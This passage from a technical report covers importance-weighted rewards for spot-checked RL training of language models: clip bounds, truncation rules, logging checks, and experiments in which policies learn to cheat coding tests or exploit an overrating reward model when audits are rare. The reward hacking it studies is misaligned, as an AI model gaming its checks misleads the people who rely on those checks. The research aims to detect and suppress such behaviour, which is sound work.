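The correct prediction is −2.5. At λ = 0.9, on a problem the model can't solve, GAE credits the token that starts the cheat with more than 0.5 on average if the reward is at least eight tokens away. Fifty tokens before the end, the credit is about 2.98. The policy learns to cheat even though the reward is unclipped and still averages −2.5. With λ = 1, the average credit would be −2.5 at every token, however wrong the critic is.

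## Setting the clip bound from the audit rate and checking it

A designer can calculate a safe clip bound from the audit rate, p, and the size of the largest expert reward, R. No scaled reward can be larger than R/p, so the clip removes nothing if

c ≥ R/p.

This is the same as requiring the effective cap, pc, to be at least R. For expert rewards between −1 and 1, the clip bound must be at least 10 at an audit rate of 10% and at least 100 at a rate of 1%.

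### A bound that removes nothing

The correction form needs a higher bound, because the expert may strongly disagree with the cheap judge. An audited output gets a + (r − a)/p, which equals

[r − (1 − p)a]/p.

This is largest when the expert reward and the cheap reward are both extreme and have opposite signs. If the cheap reward always lies between −A and A, the lowest bound that is certain to remove nothing is

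c = [R + (1 − p)A]/p.

When both judges give rewards between −1 and 1, the bounds are:

| Audit rate | Scaled reward | Correction form |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 19 |
| 5% | 20 | 39 |
| 1% | 100 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,999 |

If only a few combinations of rewards can occur, the designer can list them and set the bound to the largest absolute value of the corrected reward. In Countdown-Code, the largest cheap and expert rewards are both 1.2, so the formula gives a bound of 7.37 at the 28% audit rate. But the lowest expert reward is −0.8, so the corrected reward never exceeds 5.94 in absolute value. The break-even bound of 2.37 is too low because it would clip some of these corrected rewards.

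The simplest way to avoid any loss is to clip the expert reward first and divide afterwards:

Z = M · min(max(r, −R), R)/p.

With a single audit rate p, clipping the expert reward at R before dividing by p gives the same result as dividing first and clipping at R/p. With several rates, the code divides each reward by its output's own rate, so each output gets the right bound. In the earlier example with coding answers audited at 50% and legal answers at 1%, a shared clip at 2 would remove 98% of the expert's reward for legal answers. A shared clip at 100 would remove nothing but would miss mistakes in the coding rewards. If an expert typed 10 instead of 1 for a coding answer, the scaled reward would be 20, well below 100. Clipping the expert reward at 1 before dividing gives the correct value of 2.

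A clip like this leaves every legitimate reward unchanged, so any reward it changes is an error. However, it misses errors that stay within the allowed range. For example, if the audit rate is configured as 1% but the program audits 5% of outputs, every scaled reward is five times too large but still within that range.

Some expert rewards, such as penalties based on the cost of an accident, have no natural limit. The designer then has to choose R by deciding how much the worst outcome should count. For the database agent whose mistakes earn −20, R must be at least 20, so the bound must be at least 400 at a 5% audit rate. If someone later lowered the audit rate to 1% and left the bound at 400, the effective cap would fall from 20 to 4. Clipping rewards before dividing them by the audit rate keeps the cap at 20 even if the rate changes.

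### The bound with the least error in one batch

A bound of R/p removes none of the noise from spot-checking. A designer might therefore look for a smaller bound that reduces the noise but adds some bias. Statisticians often judge this tradeoff by mean squared error, which here is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result of auditing every output.

Suppose the expert would give the same reward, r > 0, to all n outputs in a batch, and the code averages their clipped scaled rewards. For any c up to r/p, each audited output contributes c and each unaudited output contributes zero. The average has mean pc, so its bias is pc − r, and its variance is c²p(1 − p)/n. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

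(r − pc)² + c²p(1 − p)/n.

Raising c makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

−2p(r − pc) + 2cp(1 − p)/n = 0,

and solving for c gives

c = rn/(np + 1 − p).

For r = 1 and p = 0.01, the best bound is 91 for a batch of 1,000 outputs and 39 for a batch of 64. The surviving fraction, pc/r, is np/(np + 1 − p). When audits are rare, this is close to m/(m + 1), where m is the expected number of audits in the batch. The clip helps most when a batch has hardly any audits. It reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 1.24 to 0.78 for 64 outputs, but only from 0.315 to 0.300 for 1,000.

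This calculation is misleading for a long training run. Audit noise differs from batch to batch and averages out, while the clip causes the same bias in every batch. Averaging the results of T batches divides the variance by T and leaves the bias unchanged. The unclipped average then has the smaller error once

T > 2 + (1 − p)/(np).

At a 1% audit rate, this happens by the third batch of 1,000 outputs or the fourth batch of 64. After 1,000 batches of 64, the typical error is about 0.04 without the clip and 0.61 with it.

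While the policy changes slowly, the many small steps of training average out noise, much as averaging the rewards would. The relevant n is therefore closer to the number of outputs produced while the policy stays roughly the same than to the batch size. With n = 64,000, the formula gives a bound of 99.8, almost the no-loss bound of 100.

Even for a single batch, squared error remains a poor guide to what the policy learns, because a clip can lower the error just by shrinking every reward. If the batch contains both rewards and penalties, the bound with the least error depends on how nearly they cancel. For the earlier batch with 600 good and 400 bad outputs, the average expert reward is 0.2 and this bound is about 29. For 500 good and 500 bad outputs, the average and the bound are both zero. A bound of zero discards every audit, even though the policy could learn from those audits which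 outputs to make more likely and which to avoid.

### Rules for truncating importance weights

Statisticians have studied a similar problem with importance weights, which correct for sampling from the wrong distribution by giving large weights to values the sample underrepresents. When outputs are audited at rate p, an audited output has a weight of 1/p and an unaudited one has a weight of zero. Capping large weights is called truncation. Most truncation rules set the cap from the sample size, n, and could be used to choose a clip bound.

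*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) describes a rule, proposed by Ionides in 2008, that caps each weight at √n times the mean weight, where n is the sample size. Ionides proved that the capped weights always have finite variance and that, under weak conditions, the estimate approaches the correct value as n grows. Vehtari and colleagues point out that the rule biases the largest weights downward.

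Audit weights have a mean of 1, so Ionides's cap is about √n. It leaves a weight of 1/p unchanged once √n is at least 1/p, or

n ≥ 1/p².

That takes 10,000 outputs at a 1% audit rate and a million at 0.1%. In a batch of 1,000 outputs at a 1% rate, the rule cuts the audit weight from 100 to about 32.

The rule uses the mean weight observed in the sample, which rises and falls with the number of audits. In a batch of 1,000, the cap would be about 16 with five audits and about 63 with twenty. Twenty audits would then carry sixteen times the total weight of five, instead of four times. Anyone applying the rule to audits should use the known mean of 1 instead of the observed mean.

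Vehtari and colleagues prefer to replace the largest weights with values from a smooth curve fitted to them. This wouldn't work when every output has the same audit rate. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, their method would fit the curve to about the 95 largest weights, of which about ten would be 100 and the rest zero.

Liang, Jiang and Fu derive a less severe cap in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025). They assume that the outcomes have a limited size, prove a limit on the estimate's error that holds with probability 1 − δ, and choose the cap that makes this limit as small as possible. If the weights have a finite mean square m₂, the cap is

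√(3n · m₂/ln(2/δ)).

The mean square of the audit weights is p · (1/p)² = 1/p, so the cap leaves them unchanged once n is at least ln(2/δ)/(3p). With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 123 outputs, which contain just over one audit on average.

Liang and colleagues recommend truncation because very large weights can make big errors too likely. Making a large error 100 times less likely may take about 100 times as much data without truncation, but far less with it. Their proof for truncated weights uses Bernstein's inequality, which requires a bound on the size of each term. Scaled expert rewards are already bounded by R/p, so the inequality applies to them without clipping.

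In 2021, Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proposed shrinking weights smoothly instead of cutting them off. They replace each weight w by

w/(1 − λ + λw),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With their recommended λ for 1,000 outputs and δ = 0.05, an audit weight of 100 becomes 69. They wanted a smooth formula because their weights depend on the policy's parameters and training has to compute gradients through them. An audit weight is a fixed number, so a sharp cutoff on it causes no such difficulty.

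*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that closely resembles the correction form. The method learns a decision rule from a fixed dataset. It starts with a model's prediction of each reward and adds a weighted correction where the real reward is known. If a weight exceeds a threshold, the method drops that correction and uses the prediction alone. Liu and colleagues assume the probabilities are known and rewards lie between zero and a fixed maximum. They choose the threshold that minimizes an upper bound on the mean squared error.

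With a single audit rate p, this rule keeps the audits once the number of outputs n is above about 2/p, which is 200 at a 1% rate. In smaller samples it drops all of them and leaves only the cheap judge's reward. Unequal audit rates are a bigger problem. In the example with equal numbers of coding and legal answers, if there are fewer than about 400 outputs, the rule keeps the coding audits but drops every legal one, so the policy would learn about legal answers only from the cheap judge.

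Liu and colleagues have a good reason to accept some bias. In a simple example with 1,000 people, their learning procedure chose the worse of two policies 36.5% of the time because the unclipped estimates were noisy. With a fixed dataset, the same sampling errors affect every comparison, and more computation can't remove them. A spot-checked training run draws new audits in every batch, so later audits can offset an unlucky draw.

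### When the probabilities are estimates

Researchers who study medical treatments often have to estimate the probability that a patient received the treatment, then weight the patient by 1 divided by that estimate. When an estimate is close to zero, a small error in it can change the weight greatly. Researchers then set a minimum for the estimated probabilities, which caps the weights at 1 divided by that minimum.

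In *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, Dorn (2026) sets the floor where an estimated limit on the bias equals an approximate standard error. Dorn tested this on data about right heart catheterization, a procedure for monitoring seriously ill patients. A common rule of thumb discards 18% of these patients because their estimated probabilities are too extreme. Dorn kept all of them and applied a floor of 0.068 to low probabilities. The estimated increase in deaths was 6.1 percentage points, compared with 5.8 after discarding patients.

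For 1,000 outputs audited at 1%, Dorn's default formula gives a floor of about 0.051, which would cut the audit weight from 100 to about 19. The floor is this high partly because the formula allows for errors in estimated probabilities, and audit rates have no such errors. His analysis also shows that the usual confidence intervals can be valid without truncation when the true probabilities stay away from zero, as they do when the designer keeps the audit rate at 1%.

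A simpler floor is c/(√n · ln n), where c is a constant and n is the number of outputs. Xu, Gruber and van der Laan (2026), in *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect*, tested it on simulated data and recommend setting c to 5 or 6. With c = 5 and n = 1,000, the floor is 0.0229, which would cut an audit weight of 100 to about 44.

Their results show that truncation can help a lot in a hard case. In one simulation with 1,000 people, some treatment probabilities were as low as about 2 in 10 million. Raising the constant from 1 to 5 reduced the mean squared error from 2.90 to 0.15 and also reduced the size of the bias from 1.43 to 0.08. Their method puts the weights through a nonlinear fitting step, which may be why extreme weights caused bias as well as noise. The unclipped scaled reward is unbiased, though, so clipping can only increase its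 bias.

The best constant also depended on the sample size, so the formula needs some tuning even for its intended use. Xu and colleagues got the lowest average error with a constant of 5 for 500 people and a constant of 10, the largest they tried, for 2,000 people.

Truncation lowers estimates of rewards that are never negative, as Lichtenberg and colleagues showed. Ma and Wang (2019), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, find that dropping observations with very small probabilities lowers the estimate by about the share of the population below the cutoff times that group's mean outcome. The bias remains even if the researcher knows every probability exactly. Their formula for the best cutoff assumes that probabilities can come arbitrarily close to zero, so it doesn't apply to a fixed audit rate.

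The next table applies the rules to an audit rate of 1%, where the uncut weight is 100. It uses a mean weight of 1 for Ionides's rule, δ = 0.05 in the rules that include it, and r = 1 for the least squared error.

| Rule | Audit weight, 64 outputs | Audit weight, 1,000 outputs | Outputs needed to leave it at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squared error | 39 | 91 | Never quite reaches 100 |
| Ionides | 8 | 32 | 10,000 |
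| Liang and colleagues | 72 | 100 | 123 |
| Metelli and colleagues | 36 | 69 | Never quite reaches 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 100 | About 200 |
| Dorn | 9 | 19 | 250,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, constant of 5 | 7 | 44 | About 3,700 |

For a batch of 1,000 outputs, the rules give bounds that differ by a factor of five. They would also give different bounds for two runs that differed only in batch size, although batch size doesn't affect how much a given clip distorts the average reward. For a run of a million outputs, each rule either leaves the weight at 100 or reduces it by at most a few percent.

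These rules suit researchers who have a fixed sample and can't change the probabilities behind it. The designer of a training run knows the audit weights exactly and can change them by changing the audit rate. Raising the rate from 1% to 2% halves the weight from 100 to 50 and lowers the variance for an expert reward of 1 from 99 to 49, without adding bias. Clipping at 50 with a 1% rate lowers the variance further, to about 25, but also halves the average reward, so the signal-to-noise ratio (mean divided by standard deviation) stays at 0.10. Doubling the audit rate raises it to 0.14.

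### A procedure for setting the bound

Before training, the designer can set the bound as follows:

1. Choose the expert's range of rewards and tell the expert what it is. If the ratings run from 1 to 10, subtract 5.5 first. This lowers the largest scaled reward at a 5% audit rate from 200 to 90.
2. In the code, clip the expert reward to this range. If there is a cheap reward, clip that too, and use the clipped value in both places in the correction form.
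3. Divide by the audit rate that applied to each output.
4. Calculate the largest reward that this can produce at the lowest audit rate in the run. Set any later reward clip to at least this value, or turn it off. The code should calculate the number from p, so that it stays correct if someone changes the audit rate.
5. Make the program stop with an error if a reward exceeds the calculated maximum. Only a bug can cause this, for example code that divides by p twice, and silently clipping the reward would hide it.

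The critic may have limits of its own, which the designer must check separately.

If the library's bound is hard to change, the designer can instead multiply every scaled reward by the audit rate p. An audited output then gets r and an unaudited one gets zero. In the correction form, an audited output gets r − (1 − p)a and an unaudited one gets pa. When both judges give rewards between −1 and 1, every result lies between −2 and 2, so OpenRLHF's default bound of 10 clips nothing at any audit rate.

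This multiplies the whole reward by the same number, so the training objective doesn't change. The designer must multiply the coefficient of any separate penalty by p too, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Plain gradient descent needs a learning rate 1/p times as high to take the same steps. If audit rates differ between outputs, the code should multiply all rewards by the lowest rate, because multiplying each output's reward by its own rate would undo the weighting.

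### Checking a run

Many training logs report the share of all rewards in a batch that clipping changed. With scaled rewards, this share can't rise much above the audit rate, however tight the bound is, so clipping looks harmless when the audit rate is low. The log should instead report the share of audited outputs whose rewards were clipped. If all expert rewards are +1 or −1 before scaling, and scaling takes them past a bound of 10, that share is 100%.

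The share of audited rewards that the clip changes doesn't show how much reward it removes. At a 1% audit rate, an audited reward of ±1 is scaled up to ±100. Clipping at 99 and clipping at 1 both change every such reward, but clipping at 99 removes 1% of it and clipping at 1 removes 99%. To measure the loss, the code can sum the rewards just before and just after each clip. It should keep separate sums for each size and sign of expert reward, and for each audit rate.

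Another check compares the mean scaled reward over all outputs with the mean raw expert reward over audited outputs. If every output has the same audit rate p and no clip has been applied, the first mean divided by the second equals the actual number of audits divided by the expected number, np, so the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio near p suggests the code didn't divide by the audit rate, and a ratio near 1/p suggests it divided twice. If the program audits 5% of outputs but divides by 1%, the ratio is about 5.

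The ratio is noisy when there are few audits. Its standard deviation is √((1 − p)/(np)), which is about 0.31 for one batch of 1,000 outputs at a 1% audit rate and 0.03 for a hundred such batches. If audit rates differ, the designer should compare the two means separately for each rate, because the raw mean overrepresents the outputs that the expert audits most. In the correction form, the same check works with r − a in place of r.

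Suppose an expert gives +1 to good answers, −1 to poor ones and −5 to dangerous ones, and audits 2% of outputs. The designer clips expert rewards at 5 and divides them by 0.02, but forgets that the library still has a reward clip at 10. After 100 batches of 1,000 outputs, the log might show:

| Expert reward | Audits | Scaled reward | Sum before the library's clip | Sum after it | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
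| +1 | 1,290 | +50 | +64,500 | +12,900 | 20% |
| −1 | 706 | −50 | −35,300 | −7,060 | 20% |
| −5 | 20 | −250 | −5,000 | −200 | 4% |
| All | 2,016 | | +24,200 | +5,640 | 23% |

The library's clip changed every audited reward, though these are only 2% of all rewards. The sampling and the division look right. There were 2,016 audits, close to the expected 2,000, and the mean scaled reward before the clip is 24,200/100,000 = 0.242, close to the mean raw expert reward of 484/2,016 = 0.240. After the clip, the mean scaled reward is only 0.056.

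Clipping reduced the rewards of +1 and −1 to 20% of their original size and the penalty for dangerous answers to 4%, so a dangerous answer now counts no more than a poor one. The total in the last row isn't enough to show this. It is 23% of its original size, a higher percentage than in any of the rows above it, because gains and losses partly cancel in the totals.

As with the database agent's shortcut, clipping can reverse what the policy learns. If one way of answering is good 80% of the time and dangerous 20% of the time, its true average reward is −0.2, but with an effective cap of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, the average used in training is +0.12. The library's bound needs to be 250. Raising it only to 50 would restore the ordinary rewards, but a dangerous answer would still count the same as a poor one.

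The designer can also compare the clipped reward with full auditing on a small set of outputs. The expert, or a strong automatic judge standing in for one, scores every output in the set. The code then computes the gradient twice, once with the full expert rewards and once with the average reward that each output would get under spot-checking and clipping. With the scaled reward, that average is the expert reward clipped at pc. In the correction form, it is

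(1 − p) · clip(a) + p · clip(a + (r − a)/p).

If the two gradients point in the same direction, the clip changes only the step size for this set of outputs; otherwise, it changes what the policy learns. The comparison requires no random audits, so audit noise can't obscure the difference.

A small training run with p = 1 also tests the rest of the code. Every output gets its full expert reward, so the clip at 10 in the example above has no effect. If this run learns to avoid dangerous answers and the run with 2% audits doesn't, the cause could be the clip or the noise from rare audits. To tell which, the designer can repeat the p = 1 run with expert rewards clipped at 0.2, the effective cap in the 2% run. This reproduces the clip's average effect without the audit noise. If the policy now gives dangerous answers, the clip alone can cause the problem. If it still avoids them, the designer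 should next check the noise and any later steps that depend on the size of rewards, such as GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

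## What training with large audited rewards costs, and ways to avoid them

A clip bound of R/p keeps the average reward correct but does not reduce the noise from rare, large rewards. Three papers from autumn 2026 report experiments that trained language models with random audits. None compares runs with and without a reward clip, but they show how the noise can harm training, and one includes a run whose rewards match those a clip would have produced.

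### Rare large fines and frequent small ones

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps, with 512 responses per step, against a small learned reward model. Audited responses received the trusted reward minus the fine described earlier (F = 1/p times any overrating beyond the tolerance). The researchers measured quality by having two larger models from another family compare the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's.

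| Audit rate | F | Audits per step | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 10 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 26 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 102 | 71.4% |
| 100% | No fine | 512 | 75.7% |

Each win rate is an average over three runs, or two for full auditing. Auditing at a 2% rate with heavy fines barely improved the win rate over no audits, while auditing at 20% with lighter fines raised it by almost five points.

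Noise in the fines is a plausible reason for the difference in quality. If a response exceeds the tolerance by e, its average fine is e at any audit rate p, but the variance of the fine is e²(1 − p)/p, which is 49e² at a 2% rate and 4e² at 20%. About one response in ten exceeded the tolerance at the start, so a batch contained about one fined response at the 2% rate and ten at the 20% rate. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 at 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference in quality to these extreme values, because a few fined responses dominated each update.

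However, the runs also differed in their average reward. Write a for the learned reward and r for the trusted one. Since pF = 1, the average reward for a response is

(1 − p)a + pr − e = a − p(a − r) − e.

The fine contributes −e at every audit rate, but the term p(a − r) removes 2% of any overrating at the 2% rate and 20% at the 20% rate. More frequent audits therefore made the policy's reward more accurate as well as less noisy.

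To separate the effect of the fine from that of the trusted reward, the researchers also ran 5% audits without a fine. The win rate was 68.0%, 1.4 points above no audits, so the fine accounted for most of the gain at that rate. That may not hold at 20%, where the trusted reward had four times the weight. If the trusted reward's contribution grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 5.6 points at 20%, more than the whole gain there. The growth can't stay proportional up to full auditing, which gained only 9.1 points. A cleaner test would use the correction form at every rate, which would keep the average reward equal to r and change only the noise.

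With heavy fines at the 2% rate, the share of the gain in learned reward that the trusted models didn't support fell from 41% to 20%. But the trusted reward rose only from 1.67 to 1.72 standard deviations, so the policy mostly lost overrated gains without replacing them with real ones.

### The same number of audits, with and without scaling

Li and colleagues compared scaled and unscaled corrections more directly. In Countdown-Code, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps, with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt at each step. The starting model already cheated in about a quarter of its answers. The audit budget was 28% of the answers that passed the basic test, and the target reward for cheating was −0.8 in every scheme.

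One scheme, the correction form, audited each passing answer independently and gave each caught cheat a reward of −5.94. These runs didn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the expected gradient was the same as with full auditing.

Another scheme reduced noise but introduced bias. It audited whole groups of answers, starting with those that had the fewest passes on the test, because an uncaught cheat gets the largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass. A caught cheat received −0.8 without scaling, and cheats in unaudited groups kept their 1.2.

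A third scheme corrected the advantages of randomly chosen groups and scaled up that correction. For comparison, the researchers also audited every passing answer. They ran each scheme three times and tested the final models on 1,000 new problems, with eight answers per problem.

| Scheme | Audits, first run | Cheating in last ten steps, first run | Accuracy on new problems, compared with fewest passes first |
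|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first, unscaled | 1,403 | 0.08% | |
| Correction form | 1,341 | 0.82% | 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 points lower |
| Scaled group correction | 1,429 | 2.19% | 8.0, 11.5 and 10.0 points lower |
| Full auditing | 5,089 | 0.12% | 2.1 points higher, equal, and 2.2 points lower |

All four schemes nearly eliminated cheating, but the two that scaled up random audits produced models that solved fewer problems. In the second run, the biased scheme's model answered about 52% correctly, and the correction form's model answered about 41%. Some of the correction form's answers hit the length limit, but letting them continue hardly changed the gap. The biased scheme's division by the standard deviation didn't cause the gap either, because the gap was even larger without the division.

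The scaled group correction has the same expected update as full auditing, but its models did 8 to 11.5 points worse than the biased scheme's, while models trained with full auditing were within about two points of the biased scheme's. The average correction therefore wasn't at fault. Li and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the randomness of the estimate and the way the audits were distributed, but they didn't identify which part of the randomness caused it.

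The size of the loss may be specific to this setup. Every scheme used the same learning rate, which could have been too high for the noisier ones. The corrections apply only to cheats, so most of their noise came early, before cheating became rare, and a run longer than 40 steps might recover some of the lost accuracy. On LeetCode, with a 4-billion-parameter model and a 33% budget, the scaled group correction was about as accurate as the biased scheme. But accuracy on new LeetCode problems barely changed even when cheating was widespread, so that test could easily have missed a difference.

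Whether small, unscaled penalties work also depends on which answers are audited. When the researchers gave caught cheats −0.8 but audited groups in random order, 50% of Countdown-Code answers were cheating by the end. Choosing which groups to audit wasn't enough at low audit rates either. With a 10% budget in LeetCode, auditing the groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 40% and 45% in two runs. Multiplying the corrections to the advantages by 3.1 reduced it to 0.04%, and the scaled group correction reduced it to 0.82%, in one run each. So the large values lowered accuracy in one environment, but they stopped nearly all the cheating at a low audit rate in the other.

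### A run equivalent to a reward clip

Li and colleagues also ran the correction form with a milder target that gave cheats an average reward of 0.2, the same as honest failures. A caught cheat then received 1.2 + (0.2 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −2.37, and all other rewards stayed the same. Clipping the original rewards at a magnitude of 2.37 would have changed −5.94 to the same value and left the others unchanged, so this run shows the effect of that clip.

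With the penalty cut by more than half, 14.7% of answers in the last ten steps were cheating, compared with 0.8% at full size. This fits the earlier calculation, in which cheating and honest failure earn the same reward at a bound of 2.37. The smaller penalty didn't improve accuracy either, with 36.6% of answers correct, against 38.7% at full size. The comparison rests on one run of each kind.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits large corrections. When the researchers added this division to the full-size correction form, cheating in the last ten steps rose to 19.1% and the share of correct answers rose to 42.5%, again in a single run. Limiting the corrections may therefore have reduced harmful noise, but it also removed much of the pressure against cheating.

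### When less noise is worth some bias

A short calculation shows when a biased, quieter gradient can beat an unbiased, noisy one. Let g be the true gradient, and let the estimate have mean m and total variance V. For a small step with learning rate η, the expected improvement in the average reward J is roughly

η(g · m) − (L/2)η²(|m|² + V),

where L measures how sharply J curves. The first part is the gain from moving in a useful direction. The second is the loss from steps that are too long or go sideways, and noise adds to it. With the best learning rate for each estimate, the improvement is proportional to

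cos²θ / (1 + V/|m|²),

where θ is the angle between m and g, as long as θ is below 90 degrees. Bias turns m away from g and lowers the numerator, while noise raises the denominator.

Suppose an unbiased estimate has a noise ratio V/|m|² of 9, so it makes 1/10 of the progress the exact gradient would. A biased estimate with cos θ = 0.8 and a noise ratio of 1 makes 0.64/2, or 0.32, of that progress, so it improves the policy about three times as fast. With a batch a hundred times larger, the noise ratios fall to 0.09 and 0.01, and the fractions rise to about 0.92 and 0.63. The unbiased estimate now does better, because a larger batch reduces noise but not bias.

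This makes bias most attractive in short runs with few audits per batch. Li and colleagues used their biased scheme in that kind of run, and their method of choosing audits also left only the cheats with the smallest advantages unaudited.

A clip doesn't necessarily offer the same trade-off. If it changes only the step size, then the angle, the noise ratio and the best possible progress stay the same. If rewards differ in size, cutting the largest can lower the noise ratio, but it also turns m away from g. For the database agent, the clip reversed the direction. Once the angle θ exceeds 90 degrees, every step makes the policy worse on average, however little noise there is.

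### A correction of fixed length

Moya and colleagues reached 95.2% correctness while auditing a quarter of accepted responses. Their method never passes the size of the audit weights to the model, so this result doesn't show that large weights do little harm.

At each of 20 rounds, they sampled 16 responses and computed an ordinary GRPO step from the automatic checker's rewards. They then estimated the direction that makes wrong accepted responses more likely. Each audited wrong response counted as 1/p, which is 4 at a 25% audit rate, and all others counted as zero. They subtracted the average for the other responses to the same prompt and multiplied the result by the score vector. From this direction they removed any part that would change the checker's acceptance rate, leaving a vector v. The final update was

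Δθ = d − b · v/|v|,

where d is the GRPO step and b is the length of that step, or a fixed minimum if the step is shorter.

Dividing v by its own length cancels the factor 1/p, so clipping at 1 would have changed every reward of 4 to 1 and still produced exactly the same update. The experiment therefore tests whether sparse audits can supply a useful direction, but doesn't test the downsides of large rewards.

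A fixed-length correction has a drawback at low audit rates. It is the same length whether a round has one caught error or ten, and a round with none gets no correction. At the start, 39% of responses were accepted errors. If these occurred independently, about 81% of rounds would include a caught error at a 25% audit rate, but only about 6% would at a 1% rate. The corrections in those few rounds would be no larger, so the average strength of the correction would fall with the audit rate, much as a clipped reward's does.

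The experiment was also small. The model had half a billion parameters, each run used 72 audits on average, and the final test sampled four responses to each of 32 prompts for each of five training runs. When Li and colleagues adapted the method to Countdown-Code and audited 28% of passing answers, cheating rose to 65% by the end of training, compared with 15% without the part of the method that protects the acceptance rate. Each figure comes from a single run, and they had changed how the method computes its projection because the original version made the model collapse within one training step.

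### Training only on audited outputs

If training uses no cheap reward, a designer can avoid large rewards altogether by dropping the unaudited outputs. With the scaled reward, those outputs get zero, so the gradient estimate from a batch of N outputs is

(1/N) Σ Mᵢrᵢsᵢ/p = (1/(Np)) Σ rᵢsᵢ,

where the second sum covers only the audited outputs. The right-hand side contains no scaled rewards. It adds up ordinary expert rewards and divides by Np, the expected number of audits, instead of N. The large values of r/p only compensate for averaging over outputs that contribute nothing.

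Most trainers divide by the number of outputs they receive, so passing on only the audited outputs gives an average over the actual number of audits. When every output has the same audit rate, the audited outputs are a fair sample of the batch. If the batch has at least one audit, the expected gradient therefore equals that of the fully audited batch. Batches without an audit give no update, which makes the average update smaller but doesn't change its direction. Because the largest reward is R, a clip at R removes nothing.

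The same expected direction requires a few conditions:

- The audits must be random. If audit rates differ, each reward needs a weight of the lowest rate divided by its own rate, and the code must divide by a fixed number instead of the sum of the weights. These weights never exceed 1.
- Unaudited outputs must have no reward of their own that the designer wants to keep.
- Any penalty for moving away from the starting model must use the same outputs and the same divisor, so that its weight relative to the expert reward doesn't change.

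This method also makes a critic more useful. In the earlier example where the expert gives 1 to every response, even a perfect critic removed only about 1% of the noise. If the critic trains only on audited outputs, its targets are all 1, so it learns to predict 1 and every audited advantage is zero. It no longer needs large targets, so the problems with clipping them disappear. The critic removes less noise when it can't predict the expert's verdict. If 60% of responses earn +1 and the rest −1, it predicts 0.2 and removes only about 4% of the noise.

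GRPO needs at least two audited answers to a prompt to compare them, so the designer should audit whole groups. Each audited group then gets the same advantages as under full auditing, even when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the groups are sampled at random, the expected update again has the same direction as under full auditing.

When the policy trains only on audited outputs, it learns nothing from the rest. At a 1% audit rate, a batch of 1,000 gives the policy about ten outputs to train on, and generating the others wastes computation unless they have another use. Dropping them also discards any information the cheap reward provides about them.

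Li and colleagues tried one version of this in Countdown-Code, training only on the groups with the fewest passes, which they had audited. It matched the biased scheme on cheating and on correctness during training. But its responses grew to an average of 1,148 tokens, compared with 749, and on new problems 34% gave no answer, almost always because they reached the length limit. Because the audited groups weren't a random sample, this single run doesn't show whether random audits would have the same problem.

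### A cheap reward closer to the expert's

The correction form has lower variance when the cheap reward agrees more closely with the expert's. Suppose the cheap judge and the expert each give +1 or −1 and disagree on a share ε of outputs. At audit rate p, the average variance is then 4ε(1 − p)/p. With a 1% audit rate, it is 39.6 if they disagree on 10% of outputs and 4.0 if they disagree on 1%.

The designer can reduce the average variance further by using the factor b from the first section to give the cheap reward only part of its weight. The best value is b = 1 − 2ε, which lowers the average variance to 4ε(1 − ε)(1 − p)/p. With 10% disagreement, b is 0.8 and the variance falls from 39.6 to 35.6. With 40% disagreement, b is 0.2 and the variance falls from 158 to 95, slightly below the 99 of the plain scaled reward. With the best b, even a weak cheap judge does not raise the average variance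 above that of the plain scaled reward.

A more accurate cheap judge makes large rewards rarer, but not necessarily smaller. At a 1% audit rate, if the expert gives −1 and the cheap judge gives +1, the corrected reward is 1 − 2/0.01 = −199, however rare such disagreements are. Corrected rewards shrink only when the expert gives graded rewards and the cheap judge comes close to them. If the expert gives 0.7 and the cheap judge gives 0.6, the corrected reward is 0.6 + 0.1/0.01 = 10.6.

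The cheap judge can be trained on past audits, but the code must finalize each output's cheap reward a before it selects outputs to audit. If the judge first learned from an output's audit and then supplied a for that same output, a would match the expert reward r on every audited output. The corrections would then be zero, and errors on unaudited outputs would go uncorrected.

The designer also has to keep measuring disagreement between judges, because the policy learns to produce whatever the non-expert judge overrates. Wang and colleagues compared two learned reward models and audited an output when their disagreement passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of outputs would be audited, but the share rose to 8.2% as the policy changed.

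### More audits from a less expensive judge

With a fixed budget, halving the price of an audit doubles the audit rate, which halves the largest scaled reward. A designer might lower the price by shortening the expert's task, for example by asking for a verdict on one claim instead of a full review. The average scaled reward stays correct only if the shorter task gives the same reward on average as the full one.

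More audits may bring diminishing returns. In Wang and colleagues' runs, increasing the audit rate from 2% to 5% raised the win rate by 3.7 points, but quadrupling the audit rate to 20% raised it by only another 0.5. The three runs at 5% varied enough that the exact pattern is uncertain.

If the less expensive judge makes mistakes of its own, the designer can use it between the cheap reward and the expert. Let h be this middle judge's reward and q its audit rate, and let M₁ and M₂ mark separate random audits by the middle judge and the expert. The reward

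a + M₁(h − a)/q + M₂(r − h)/p

has mean a + (h − a) + (r − h) = r, so the middle judge's errors cancel on average. The middle judge must also score every output that the expert audits, since the last term needs h.

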